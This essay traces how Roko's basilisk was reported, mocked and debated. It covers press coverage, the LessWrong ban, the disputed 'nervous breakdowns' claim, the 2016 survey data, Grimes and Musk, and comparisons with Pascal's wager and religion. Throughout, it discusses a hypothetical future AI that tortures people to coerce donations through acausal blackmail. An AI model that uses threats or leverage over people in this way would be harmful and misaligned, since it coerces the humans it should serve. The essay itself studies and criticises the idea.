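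Towards the end Auerbach wrote that believing in the basilisk "may simply be a 'referendum on autism,' as a friend put it". The remark is vague, but Bensinger reasonably took it to mean that many LessWrong users accepted Roko's argument and did so because they were autistic. Auerbach gave no evidence for either claim. The remark also fits poorly with the rest of his article, in which he had just explained the fear as a consequence of certain views about rational choice. People can defend their views, but they cannot answer a diagnosis in the same way. A commenter under Bensinger's post said that the one badly affected person they had in mind did not seem autistic at all, but felt very strong emotions and tended towards anxiety and obsession.

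### Business Insider and xkcd

Business Insider published its version on 6 August 2014, less than three weeks after Slate. The article ended with the moral "You better help the robots make the world a better place", which Bensinger quotes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. It warned that otherwise the robots would find out and kill you for having stood in their way.

By this point, nearly everything specific to Roko's argument had disappeared. Business Insider's moral was that robots kill people out of resentment, which a reader could dismiss as silly without learning anything about the views LessWrong users held. The advice had also reversed, with Business Insider telling its readers that they should help.

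Yudkowsky wrote his long explanation on Reddit the next day, complaining about "Internet trolls who are happy to tell you in a loud authoritative voice" what he had been thinking. Four years after the event, he was correcting press articles in a comment thread that most of their readers would never see.

Later that year the basilisk reached xkcd, a webcomic popular with programmers and scientists. Strip number 1450 is about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to persuade the other to let it out. The basilisk appears in the hover text, an extra joke shown when the reader holds the cursor over the picture, which describes an AI that eternally torments everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people". The joke depends on readers already knowing that such people exist and are laughed at. Slate had written of "at least some" members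 of a forum, while the comic presented them as a recognisable type of person.

Yudkowsky also joked about the basilisk. RationalWiki quotes a 2014 remark in which he imagined future superintelligences simulating people who talk about it and condemning them to "an eternity of forum posts" on the subject.

### The strongest case against LessWrong

The jokes were often unfair, but the critics had a serious case, starting with the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong and led its thinking on AI, treated the idea as too dangerous to discuss, and the site banned discussion of it for five years. He also declined to give all his reasons. Outsiders had little else to go on, so they reasonably assumed that he took the danger seriously.

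RationalWiki's editors acknowledge that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the basilisk, but write that both "advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". Yudkowsky expected a superintelligent AI, thought that a perfect copy of a person is that person, and had invented timeless decision theory. He also taught his readers to "shut up and multiply", meaning to weigh even tiny probabilities by the size of the outcome and accept the answer. In his best-known example, he judged it better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for a vast enough number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye.

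One of the sharpest commenters under Bensinger's post turned this into an argument that Roko's conclusion seems to follow if a future AI can torture people, even dead ones, has utilitarian values, and reasons as timeless decision theory recommends. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky and his institute had come close to officially holding all of these premises in 2010, so Yudkowsky ought to have believed Roko. He asked whether Yudkowsky had lied about rejecting the argument.

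The idea also had roots in the institute's own circle. In March 2010, four months before Roko's post, Armstrong wrote on LessWrong about "acausal blackmail", which he said Yudkowsky had described at a Singularity Institute workshop on decision theory. RationalWiki's editors believe that people at the institute were discussing something like the basilisk by July. They report that Roko was an intern there, and the person with the nightmares belonged to it too. Three years later Michael Anissimov, who had run the institute's advocacy before leaving, told his political allies that people were "foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously".

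The institute's supporters presented its work as the most important in the world, and RationalWiki's editors recall that it once claimed to save eight lives for every dollar donated. Someone who believes this can find it hard to justify keeping any money. The day before he posted the basilisk, Roko wrote about the strain this put on donors. He discussed how a good altruist could give everything to the cause without feeling guilty about neglecting his family, and he reported that some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the sums they gave away.

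Auerbach's main worry was the prestige and money that rich people in the technology industry were giving to a man with "messianic ambitions" who was convinced of his own infallibility. He expected neither the basilisk nor a friendly superintelligence to come out of Yudkowsky's projects, which as far as he could see consisted of papers and conferences. He wrote that he feared the basilisk less than "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", and he cited the torture and the dust specks. He asked what reasoning that lets a few people suffer for a large enough benefit would permit against a columnist whose article slowed the arrival of a friendly AI. The article ends with a mock prayer to Yudkowsky for mercy.

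### Bensinger's reply and the end of the ban

Moderators lifted the ban in October 2015, after more than five years. RationalWiki's editors think the ban ended because the basilisk was so well known outside LessWrong that silence had become pointless. LessWrong's wiki gained a full page setting out the argument and the objections to it. Bensinger, who had worked on the page, announced it in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* and told users they were welcome to send people there. Moderators could still delete or discourage particularly poor discussions.

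He first corrected the idea that LessWrong had accepted Roko's reasoning. Anyone with a few points from other users' votes could publish there, so a post did not show what other users thought, and they had promptly rejected this one. He objected that Auerbach's article "glosses over the question" of how many users, if any, believed in the basilisk. He also put some of the blame on LessWrong's moderators. They had prevented users from explaining their views, he wrote, and a "stew of rumors and partly-understood forum logs" had taken the place of those explanations.

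He then turned to the claim about money. In the original discussion, a commenter named Gerard had told Roko that threats of torture would not bring in donations but would produce a mob with pitchforks at the institute's gates. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Bensinger thought the critics had confused a conditional statement with an argument. Roko had claimed that if people build this AI, it will punish those who gave too little. Someone who believes that can either give more or refuse to build the AI, and Roko recommended refusing. The mistake matters because it turns the embarrassment of having hosted a bad argument into an accusation of extortion, of using that argument to frighten people out of their money.

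Bensinger also attributed the spread of the mistake to "citogenesis", in which a claim gains authority by passing from one publication to another without anybody checking it. He noticed that RationalWiki's editors had described the basilisk as an argument "used" to raise money without saying who had used it, and he believed that other sites had taken the claim from there. His examples were Business Insider's moral and a similar summary on the site Outer Places, whose writer said Roko claimed that everybody should work "to appease an omnipotent AI".

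Finally, he complained about the tone, because an amusing takedown can make readers think that only the members of one odd forum care about the questions involved. He compared it to an attack on string theory written for readers who have never heard of the theory, in which the only believers mentioned are amateurs on a physics forum. Philosophers and computer scientists do disagree about Newcomb's problem, and how an agent can bind itself in advance is a serious research question.

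### How well the reply works

The evidence for copying is good in general but weaker for the claim Bensinger cared about most. MetaFilter's thread began with sentences from RationalWiki, and Grunge's later article *Roko's Basilisk* credits Slate for its account of uproar and stress among LessWrong's users. However, neither of Bensinger's two examples mentions donations. They show writers reversing Roko's argument, a mistake each could have made independently because a story about a god that demands service is more familiar than a technical objection to a plan for AI. Bensinger presented the chain of copying as his best reconstruction and did not show that either site had used RationalWiki.

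Roko's own text also made the misreading easy. He wrote that the threat would "act as an incentive to get people to donate more", and he considered both giving more and his lottery scheme as ways to avoid punishment. Bensinger's statement that "the opposite is true" therefore fits Roko's conclusion better than it fits the whole post, part of which did advise donors on how to escape.

None of this amounts to using the basilisk to raise money, and Bensinger is right on that charge. He challenged others to produce an example, which would have been easy if one existed, and RationalWiki's editors had good reason to look. The closest thing in their article is a request that MIRI posted on LessWrong in April 2014 for frightening stories about AI taking over the world, which the editors say it wanted for marketing. The request involved no threat against people who did not donate. By March 2021 the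 editors had removed the statement that people "used" the argument to raise money. They still wrote that it "suggests" people should support the cause financially, although the same article explains that Roko wanted the institute to change its plans.

The charge that LessWrong believed in the basilisk is also wrong, at least as a description of the community. Gwern, a prolific writer on the site, reported that "only a few" users seemed to take it very seriously, and he found it funny that outsiders so confidently described believers they had never met. In a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, which RationalWiki's editors cite, 142 of 1,606 respondents (8.8%) said they had felt anxiety about the basilisk. Another 189 (11.8%) had felt it only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) had felt none. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for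 all users. A person can also be anxious about an idea without believing it. The figures are compatible with Auerbach's "at least some" if he meant fear, but they don't support the picture of a community in a panic.

The argument from shared premises is weaker than it looks, because people who accept nine of an argument's ten steps need not accept its conclusion if the tenth is false. RationalWiki's editors list about a dozen assumptions behind the basilisk and note that a long chain of conditions makes a story less probable. LessWrong's users could believe in superintelligence and timeless decision theory and still deny that any living person knows a future AI well enough for it to blackmail them. The commenter who reduced the argument to three premises had left out the one about knowing the AI. Bensinger also replied to him that the institute had never adopted utilitarianism as a design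 for AI. Yudkowsky had endorsed the view that two separate harms of the same kind are exactly twice as bad as one, but it does not follow that programmers should build this rule into a machine, or that the machine would ever find torture the best way to follow it.

Some of Bensinger's critics made a more modest and more defensible claim. A commenter called anon85 agreed that LessWrong's users did not believe in the basilisk, but objected that some had found it plausible when they should have found it ridiculous. He wrote that people would be right to mock them for that. Bensinger answered that he would be greatly surprised if Yudkowsky saw even a 5% chance that a quick repair could make the argument work on humans. Anon85 guessed that Yudkowsky saw about a 10% chance that some version worked. Both were guessing, and about slightly different things, but they no longer disagreed much about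 whether LessWrong believed in the basilisk.

Another user defended taking such small chances seriously as ordinary practice in safety engineering. He said that a good programmer assumes there may be a hole in his code even when he can't find one, and that German nuclear power stations train even their office staff not to cut themselves on paper. Anon85 replied that a programmer who suspects a hole asks other experts to examine the code instead of searching for it alone in secret. The analogy supports Anon85, because checking by outsiders is a large part of what makes engineering safe, and Yudkowsky had prevented it on the forum where the people best able to do it were gathered. Yudkowsky's defender answered that when code might be dangerous one can simply not run it, but by 2014 people were already discussing the basilisk on other sites.

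The criticism of the ban is therefore entirely valid, and Bensinger conceded it. A more general criticism of LessWrong's reasoning is valid in part. Its users learned to take tiny chances of enormous harm seriously, and Yudkowsky, the site's leading figure, defended the ban with a version of the same reasoning. That shows a weakness in how he handled improbable dangers, though the users who objected to the ban at the time often reasoned from the same principles.

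Bensinger's complaint about tone applies more to Business Insider than to Slate. Auerbach told Slate's readers that Newcomb's problem had "baffled no end of decision theorists" and called Yudkowsky a prominent contributor to academic discussions, so he can't fairly be accused of presenting the subject as a forum's private hobby. But the mockery lasted longer than his caveats. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, described the basilisk as "basically a meme used to mock LW, or tech geeks more broadly", while adding that it was unclear how seriously anybody had taken it.

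Bensinger did not answer Auerbach's worry about ambition and money, and the history of the basilisk does not settle it. Yudkowsky's conduct in 2010 partly supports the complaint about infallibility, since he asked people to trust his judgement but would not fully disclose his reasons. The rest depends on how the institute spent its donations, what it promised donors, and whether outsiders could hold it to account, all of which Auerbach could have asked about even without Roko's post.

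## The claim that readers had nervous breakdowns

Accounts of the ban often said that Roko's post had driven people to mental collapse. In 2021 Wikipedia's article on LessWrong gave this as the reason for the ban: Yudkowsky "had stated that it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". Neither the Wikipedia editors nor the journalists before them identified any such reader. But some readers did suffer, and Yudkowsky did write that the post had harmed people.

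### How one person became several

Roko had mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who was having terrible nightmares. In 2021 a LessWrong user posted an account from that person, who remained anonymous. The person had at times been anxious about timeless decision theory, acausal blackmail and the idea that we might be living in a simulation, but not about the basilisk in particular. These anxieties occurred during a visiting fellowship at the Institute in 2009–10, and also earlier. The person would not call any of it a nervous breakdown, thought an observer would have noticed little out of the ordinary, and had been free of the problem for about ten years. The account is the only first-hand evidence about the nightmares, though it came eleven years late and a friend of the community might want to play the matter down.

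The phrase "nervous breakdown" was in print by July 2012, when the journalist Nitasha Tiku of the New York Observer mentioned a rumour that LessWrong had removed the discussion "after a reader had a nervous breakdown". Two years later, Auerbach wrote in Slate that several people on LessWrong had suffered nightmares because of Roko and were close to breaking down, and he named Yudkowsky as his source. Wikipedia's editors changed this to say that people had actually broken down.

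In October 2021, a newcomer questioned Wikipedia's wording and added that, if it was accurate, it raised unkind questions about the mental health of "a seemingly significant portion" of the rationalist community. Another user found it funny that one person had become "some" and then a significant portion. Auerbach's sentence still circulates, and *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes it without expressing doubt.

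### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2010

Most LessWrong users who disputed the claim in 2021 traced it to Roko's sentence about the nightmares. One called it "almost entirely fabricated" because he could find nothing else like it in the original thread. Another, a former Wikipedia administrator, said Roko's remark had been garbled as people repeated it.

A second source is RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*. It preserves a notice in which Yudkowsky told users to stop discussing the topic. He wrote that the original version of the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be enough to justify shutting down the discussion even if nothing in it was true, as he hoped.

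Auerbach had some basis for what he wrote, since Yudkowsky had said that the post had harmed more than one reader. But Auerbach seems to have combined this notice with Roko's remark, and he got the details wrong. Yudkowsky did not mention breakdowns, and the person with the nightmares had been anxious before Roko posted anything.

The notice is weak evidence of how much harm there was. Yudkowsky gave no number, did not say what the damage was, and was defending an unpopular decision. Its date is also uncertain. RationalWiki's editors place it within four hours of Roko's post, but in December 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that he had not realized at the time that the post could do immediate damage to vulnerable people. The notice also refers to "the banned topic", as if the ban were already in force, so he may have written it later.

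Yudkowsky's 2014 Reddit explanation of the ban doesn't mention the distress. In 2021 one of his defenders cited it as a direct refutation of Wikipedia's sentence. The explanation shows that he had another reason for the ban, but it doesn't show that distress played no part.

### The dispute over Wikipedia's wording

The newcomer had first asked a rationalist forum in Berkeley whether the story was a joke. Members replied, some angrily, that it was false, but nobody could offer evidence that would satisfy Wikipedia's editors or a statement in which Yudkowsky denied it. On LessWrong, several users answered that asking for such evidence put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since nobody can cite a source to show that someone didn't say something. The former administrator added that an editor who demands strong evidence to remove a claim but not to include it doesn't understand how Wikipedia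 works.

One user checked the three sources cited for the sentence. The first did not mention breakdowns, the second was Slate's article, and the third described the story as a rumour. By Wikipedia's standards, the editors should have removed or reworded the sentence. But much of it was defensible, because Yudkowsky had reported harm to readers and called that harm sufficient reason to end the discussion. Only the "nervous breakdowns" had no support, but the critics treated the whole sentence as false.

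LessWrong's deletions had made the question harder to settle. A user searched the site for the opening words of Yudkowsky's angry reply and still got a result, but the comment was gone. The user thought the administrators might be able to recover it, though even if they did, Wikipedia's editors could not have cited it. RationalWiki's screenshots were the best evidence of what Yudkowsky had written, but few LessWrong users trusted that site.

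Some blamed RationalWiki for the entire affair. In the LessWrong thread *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), one user wrote that RationalWiki's editors had mistaken a single post for the secret belief of everyone on the forum. He argued that RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so every journalist who looked up LessWrong found the story and repeated it, a process he noted some people call citogenesis. Citogenesis describes the step from Slate to Wikipedia fairly well, but it does not explain where the report of harm came from. RationalWiki's editors had kept a statement by Yudkowsky that LessWrong's moderators had not kept.

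Wikipedia's editors have since rewritten the articles on LessWrong and the basilisk. The LessWrong article now mentions only Yudkowsky's concern that the post could distress readers. An older version of the basilisk article credited him with reporting that users had panicked. The current version adds that people later dismissed such reports as "exaggerations or inconsequential", and it cites LessWrong's wiki, a 2018 article in Vice and Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation. Two of the three sources come from the people the story embarrassed. The new wording is better on breakdowns, but it gives readers too little reason to think that anybody was hurt.

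### How many people were affected

LessWrong's own wiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, reasonably complains that writers who described a frightened community cited no evidence except the moderators' behaviour. It also concedes that the ban made good information hard to collect. Gwern remarked that only a few users took the idea very seriously, but this was an informed impression, and he did not count them either.

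RationalWiki's editors don't say how many worried readers emailed them, and they cite only one example from LessWrong itself. Some of these readers were distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. The editors also report that commenters under Roko's post complained that just reading it had made their punishment more likely.

Roko was one of the people affected. In a comment regretting that he had ever learned about these ideas, he put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500. He called this "not a very small one", which is reasonable when the harm is endless punishment. At least a handful of people were affected, counting Roko, the person at the Institute, those in the December 2010 reports and the reader who became distressed after learning of the censorship, though some of the reports may overlap.

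The only systematic figures come from a survey of people connected with LessWrong, including readers who had moved to related blogs and forums. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that the survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and drew 3,083 respondents. The organiser, who posted as ingres, included a whole section on the basilisk because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation.

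Of those who answered the first question, 1,521 (73.2%) knew what the thought experiment was. Only 323 people said they had read the argument in Roko's own post, compared with 314 who had found it on RationalWiki. We can therefore learn little from the survey about the people who read the post in July 2010.

Asked if Roko's argument was correct, 75 people (5.1%) said yes and 1,055 (71.8%) said no. Another 339 (23.1%) thought it correct but said that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. The organiser had expected no more than a couple of percent to say yes. However, eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was, and in almost any poll about 4% of people will agree with something absurd. Only about 36 of the 75, or 2.4% of those who answered, also considered such ideas dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is the kind of danger the argument describes.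 In the full sample, 253 people thought such thought experiments were dangerous because they make everyone involved look foolish, four times the 63 who worried about decision theory alone.

About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, but under the question's wording even a moment's unease could count. A question about the longest time they had spent worrying is more useful.

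| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

The organiser wrote that 93.8% of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure mistakenly includes people who had never worried. Without them it is 711 out of 804, or 88%. Most people's worry did pass quickly, though 93 people reported worrying for a day or more. When the survey took place, 29 respondents (1.8%) said they were currently worried, and another 60 said they were, but only because they worried about everything.

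The figures for lasting worry are too small to trust individually. Six people reported worrying for nine months or longer, but the same number claimed to have read the whole of *Synthesis*, a story the organiser had made up to catch people who tick every box. The answers are also inconsistent, as at least 473 people said how long they had worried without having said that they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Some may have counted time spent thinking about it.

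The organiser also tested Auerbach's suggestion that belief in the basilisk was a "referendum on autism". Respondents with autism were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but the difference was much larger for those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Respondents reported their own conditions, and some had diagnosed themselves. The pattern still matches the 2010 accounts of readers with obsessive tendencies, and it suggests that the readers at risk were those already prone to this kind of worry, whatever they thought of timeless decision theory.

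The organiser also found that people who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to MIRI, and so were people who had ever worried about it. But the believers gave only $6,601, about 5% of the total and no more than their share of respondents. The organiser suspected that people capable of worrying about the basilisk also worry about AI in general and donate for that reason. The survey could not test this, and the organiser warned that one person lying about their finances could spoil the numbers.

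### Rare distress and no distress

Respondents chose to take part, and no clinician assessed any of them. Readers who suffered most in 2010 may have left the community long before 2016, or avoided a survey with a section on the subject. The organiser found only eight people who skipped the first question on the basilisk and then answered the question after the section, so few respondents seem to have avoided the section. That count would not include people who had left the community.

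If one reader in 1,000 suffered badly, even a perfectly random sample of 1,518 people would have about a one in five chance of including none of them. The survey is good evidence that the community was not in a panic, but it can't rule out a very low rate of serious distress.

A critic on LessWrong argued that if many people had been hurt, the site's version of rationality was harming them, and if few had, the moderators had overestimated the harm or were using it as an excuse. Another user replied that two to four badly affected people would have been enough to alarm a moderator, especially if he feared that one of them might give up a job or most of their savings. The evidence fits this reply best, though it doesn't show that anybody gave up either.

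People who write about punishment scenarios for a large audience have reason to take even a low rate of distress seriously. If one reader in 1,000 is vulnerable, a forum post with 2,000 readers will trouble about two people, but a magazine article with a million readers will trouble about a thousand. Repeating the story of the breakdowns may make the distress worse, because it suggests that the argument was strong enough to overwhelm people who understood it.

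A low rate of distress doesn't by itself justify silence. One LessWrong user pointed out that the site's ordinary arguments against religion could drive some believers into a serious crisis, and that nobody proposed banning those. He asked which kinds of psychological harm justified discouraging a topic. The user who had raised the danger to vulnerable readers admitted that he had no satisfactory response.

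## Grimes, Musk and the comparison with religion

In May 2018 the basilisk turned up in gossip columns, most of whose readers had never heard of LessWrong. A pun took it there.

The Canadian musician Grimes had made the pun in 2015, in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood", which features a character called Rococo Basilisk. The name combines "Roko's" with "rococo", the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. Grimes told the music channel Fuse that the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and was also rather like Marie Antoinette.

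Three years later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, thought of the same joke. An unnamed insider told the gossip column Page Six that Musk looked it up before tweeting it, saw that Grimes had already made it, and contacted her. Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?* (2018) repeats the insider's claim that Grimes said nobody had understood the joke until then. If so, very few of her listeners knew the reference, even though Slate had published its article the year before her video. Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk" on 7 May 2018, and the couple appeared together at the Met Gala in New York that evening.

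Reporters now had to explain the joke. W Magazine warned readers that most of them wouldn't find it funny even after a full explanation. Page Six, in a report that Fox News republished, explained it in one sentence, describing a future in which AI rules the world and "could punish those who did not help it into existence". Other outlets tried to explain it more fully.

### What the explainers changed

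Vice published its explanation on 8 May. The next day the science site Live Science ran one by Stephanie Pappas, *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018). On 17 May Sophie Ward wrote another for The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. In November the magazine Paper summarized the argument in an article on a new Grimes song. Each of these articles gave an altered version of the argument.

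| Version | Whom the AI punishes | Its reason | What follows for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko, 2010 | People who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income | People who foresee the punishment will give more | Nobody should build such an AI |
| Vice | Humans who did not help create it (it kills them) | They hold up progress towards "human good" | You have no excuse not to help |
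| Pappas | People who foresaw the AI and did not help, for instance by donating | It is a harsh utilitarian | You are already doomed |
| The Conversation | People who opposed or resisted its creation | To deter rebellion | You must choose between obsolescence and punishment |
| Paper | People who tried to stop it or slow it down | It regards them as enemies | You should treat AI well |

None of the four mentions that Roko was arguing against building the AI. Ward's and Paper's versions also change whom the AI punishes, from its half-hearted supporters to its opponents. In those versions Roko himself would be a target, since he wanted the Singularity Institute to drop the plan.

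The coverage distorted the decision theory most. In Vice's version, the AI kills people because they are in its way, but people who failed to help create an AI are no longer in its way once it exists. Roko's argument needed timeless decision theory to explain why the AI would punish them. Ward discussed Newcomb's problem, but she wrote that the paradox lies in whether the player believes the predictor is infallible. The dispute is over what to choose when everyone accepts that the predictor is reliable.

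Pappas stayed closest to Roko's text. She kept the rule that people who have never heard of the AI are safe, and she noticed that Roko had mentioned Musk as someone whose work in major industries would win the AI's favor. But when she quoted Yudkowsky's reasons for the ban, she left out his doubt that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed, as Slate had in 2014.

LessWrong's ban can't explain these omissions, because it had ended more than two and a half years earlier and LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* gave Roko's conclusion in a single sentence. Ending the ban helped Yudkowsky's reputation a little, as Vice and Pappas both reported the explanation he had given on Reddit, and Pappas added that Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI would not torture anyone. Ending the ban did much less to improve coverage of the argument. A writer covering a celebrity romance needs to convey a frightening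 idea in two or three sentences, which leaves no room for an objection to coherent extrapolated volition.

The warnings changed too. In November 2018 the Scottish newspaper The Herald wrote that people who learn about the basilisk "often wish they'd never learned of it". That was true of Roko and a few other LessWrong users, but the 2016 survey had found little lasting worry. The mock warning also goes back to Roko. James Felton's 2025 IFLScience article, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him telling readers who still wanted to know more that "you deserve what you get".

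### Jokes about pleasing the machine

On 29 November 2018 Grimes released "We Appreciate Power". According to the press release, which Mike Brown reproduced for the news site Inverse, the song was inspired by the North Korean band Moranbong and sung by a girl group that makes propaganda for AI. The release added that listening to the song would show the "future General AI overlords" support and make them "less likely to delete your offspring". In the lyrics, the AI will "reward us when it reigns".

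The press release reversed Roko's argument. In his post, learning about the AI put people in danger, and they had to give everything they could spare to be safe. In the press release, hearing the song makes people safer and takes only a few minutes. People who have never heard of Roko can still get the joke, since everyone understands flattering a ruler. The reference to the basilisk in "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, requires more background knowledge, and a newspaper included it in a list of details that viewers might have missed.

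The same thought lies behind the joke that people should be polite to chatbots in case the machines remember. By 2026 Grimes was making a similar argument seriously, though she hoped to bring back the species rather than protect one person from punishment. Consequence's *Grimes Calls AI “Bigger Than Jesus”* reports an interview in which she called AI "the most dangerous thing that is ever going to happen" and feared that humanity might go extinct. She hoped that if people had good relations with AIs, the AIs would take human DNA and "make more of us".

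### Pascal's wager

Writers often compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager to explain it quickly. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* calls it a futurist version of the wager, and the 2020 blog post *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* calls it a transhumanist one, after the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people who can't tell if God exists should still live as believers. Suppose *p* is the probability that God exists and *c* is what a believer gives up by living devoutly. A believer can expect *p* × ∞ − *c*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, while an unbeliever can expect only finite worldly pleasure. In the basilisk, the AI takes the place of God, a donation takes the place of devotion, and an enormous punishment takes the place of an infinite reward. Under both arguments, people should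 ignore how unlikely the story is because the stakes are so high.

Popular retellings of Pascal's wager make it look more like Roko's basilisk than it is. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?*, an explainer on a science blog, says that an unbeliever who turns out to be wrong has "literally hell to pay". Pascal relied mainly on the happiness a believer stood to gain. Roko's AI offered its donors no comparable reward, and people who had never thought about the matter would enjoy the good future anyway.

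A bigger difference is that the basilisk will exist only if people build it, which Roko wanted them not to do, whereas Pascal's readers could do nothing about whether God exists. Grimes made a related point in 2026 when she objected to people in the technology industry who say they are "building gods". She thought they were giving up responsibility for something they were making themselves. The comparison still partly holds, because a single donor can't stop everyone else from building the AI and so faces something like Pascal's choice. That may be why Roko offered his readers a lottery scheme as well as an argument against CEV.

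Roko's argument also has to give the AI a motive. Pascal relied on the Christian teaching that God rewards believers, so he didn't have to show what God would gain by doing so. Roko had to show why an AI would spend resources on punishing people when it was too late to change their decisions, and his argument fails at this step. The main objection to the basilisk therefore doesn't apply to Pascal's wager. Ward's remark that both bets "assume a vengeful Almighty" obscures this difference, because Roko's AI was supposed to punish people to create an incentive. If the AI were merely vengeful, Roko wouldn't have needed decision theory to explain the punishment.

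Ignorance also matters differently in the two arguments. Pascal told his readers that they could not avoid the bet, since declining to choose was itself a choice. In Roko's argument, people who have never heard of the AI are safe. A preacher who believed in the wager would therefore help others by spreading it, but a moderator who believed in the basilisk would have reason to delete any mention of it, because telling people about it would put them at risk.

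Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk both face the problem of rival punishers. Critics of Pascal have long pointed out that another god might punish Christians, and a rival AI might likewise punish people who helped the basilisk. If the penalties are endless, helping the basilisk risks an infinite loss from its rival, and refusing risks an infinite loss from the basilisk. Both expected losses are then infinite, so neither is larger. Comparing how probable the two punishers are helps only if the penalties are finite.

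### Singler's study of implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler made the most detailed religious comparison. In *Don’t Read This Post*, Singler (2016) announced a conference paper on how an openly secular group draws a moral boundary between itself and religion, leaving aside whether Roko's argument was valid. The finished article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, appeared on 22 May 2018, two weeks after Musk's tweet.

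Singler worked mainly from online writing. Her sources include Roko's post and Yudkowsky's reply, both preserved by RationalWiki, and two Reddit threads from 2015 in which users tried to defeat the basilisk. She also cites Yudkowsky's descriptions of his own life, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the first "ultra-intelligent machine", and a page about The Game, an internet joke in which anyone who thinks of the game loses. She read these alongside Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* and used the concept of implicit religion, which covers secular commitments that take a religious form.

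She concluded that expecting the Singularity to be a being with intentions of its own is an example of implicit religion, and that Roko's argument partly derives from older religious arguments. She found this significant because LessWrong's users treated religion as the opposite of the rationality they were trying to perfect. In the 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. Some users noticed the resemblance and said they had first met the basilisk in Sunday school.

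The article makes a good case that the basilisk resembles a religious story, but the resemblance is weaker evidence about the community's beliefs, because most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument. Singler's conclusion concerns their expectations of superintelligence in general, which were much more widespread and need other evidence. Her 2016 summary also leaves out Roko's opposition to the AI. With that included, his post looks more like a complaint that the god his colleagues planned to build would be unjust than a call to obey a god. The lottery scheme is harder to separate from religion, since a believer who buys a ticket to escape punishment is doing something close to buying an indulgence.

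Singler doesn't treat the resemblance as a refutation. In a later interview, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, she describes her position as "methodologically agnostic" and calls the basilisk an example of the "eternal tormentor model of AI". She thinks that people who speculate about the far future borrow familiar stories, mostly Protestant ones, and that an AI resembles God only if God is understood very simply, as all-knowing and all-powerful.

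In *Punished by the Future*, a 2026 conference paper, Fryderyk Kwiatkowski calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology" in which people are worth only what they contribute to a future machine. He presents it as a dark counterpart to Silicon Valley's utopian hopes. Roko seems to have meant something similar, since he set out to show that a plan for a benevolent AI could produce a monster. Greg Epstein went further in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* (2024), an article for The MIT Press Reader. He called Roko's basilisk the largest belief community formed around fear of an artificial god, ahead of Way of the Future, an AI church whose founder, the engineer Anthony Levandowski, counted a "couple thousand people". Nobody has counted that many believers in the basilisk, and only 75 people in the 2016 survey said Roko was right.

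### Ridicule and other warnings about suffering

Mockery of the basilisk easily spreads to other warnings about AI. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* advises readers against looking the story up, but adds that doing so would show them "what kind of crazy" lies behind talk of superintelligence. It accepts that some people who warn about AI don't believe in any version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows what powers rationalists expect a superintelligence to have. That is a fair point, but an AI could be dangerous with far smaller powers. In 2018 a columnist for the Canadian magazine Maclean's wrote that people of ordinary intelligence would find the idea "outlandish, dumb and easy to dismiss". LessWrong's users had also dismissed it, but they gave reasons, and readers could check whether those reasons applied to the next scenario. The columnist's verdict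 rests on how strange the idea sounds, and any warning about astronomical future suffering sounds strange at first.

LessWrong's wiki article on the basilisk connects this with Peter Hurford's argument about "weirdness points". Hurford thinks that defending several unusual ideas at once makes listeners less likely to consider each one, because they conclude that the speaker is prone to odd beliefs. The blogger Ozy Frantz replies that looking weird attracts people who are open to unfamiliar ideas, and that an audience attracted by conventional opinions may be more shocked by a single strange one. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Hurford nor Frantz tested them.

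The effect on people who later hear about suffering risks can therefore only be inferred. Ridicule probably makes them less willing to listen, mainly because suffering risks resemble the basilisk. Someone who already knows "an AI that tortures people" as a joke about Musk's girlfriend may mistake a serious scenario for the same joke before learning that it involves no threats or decision theory.

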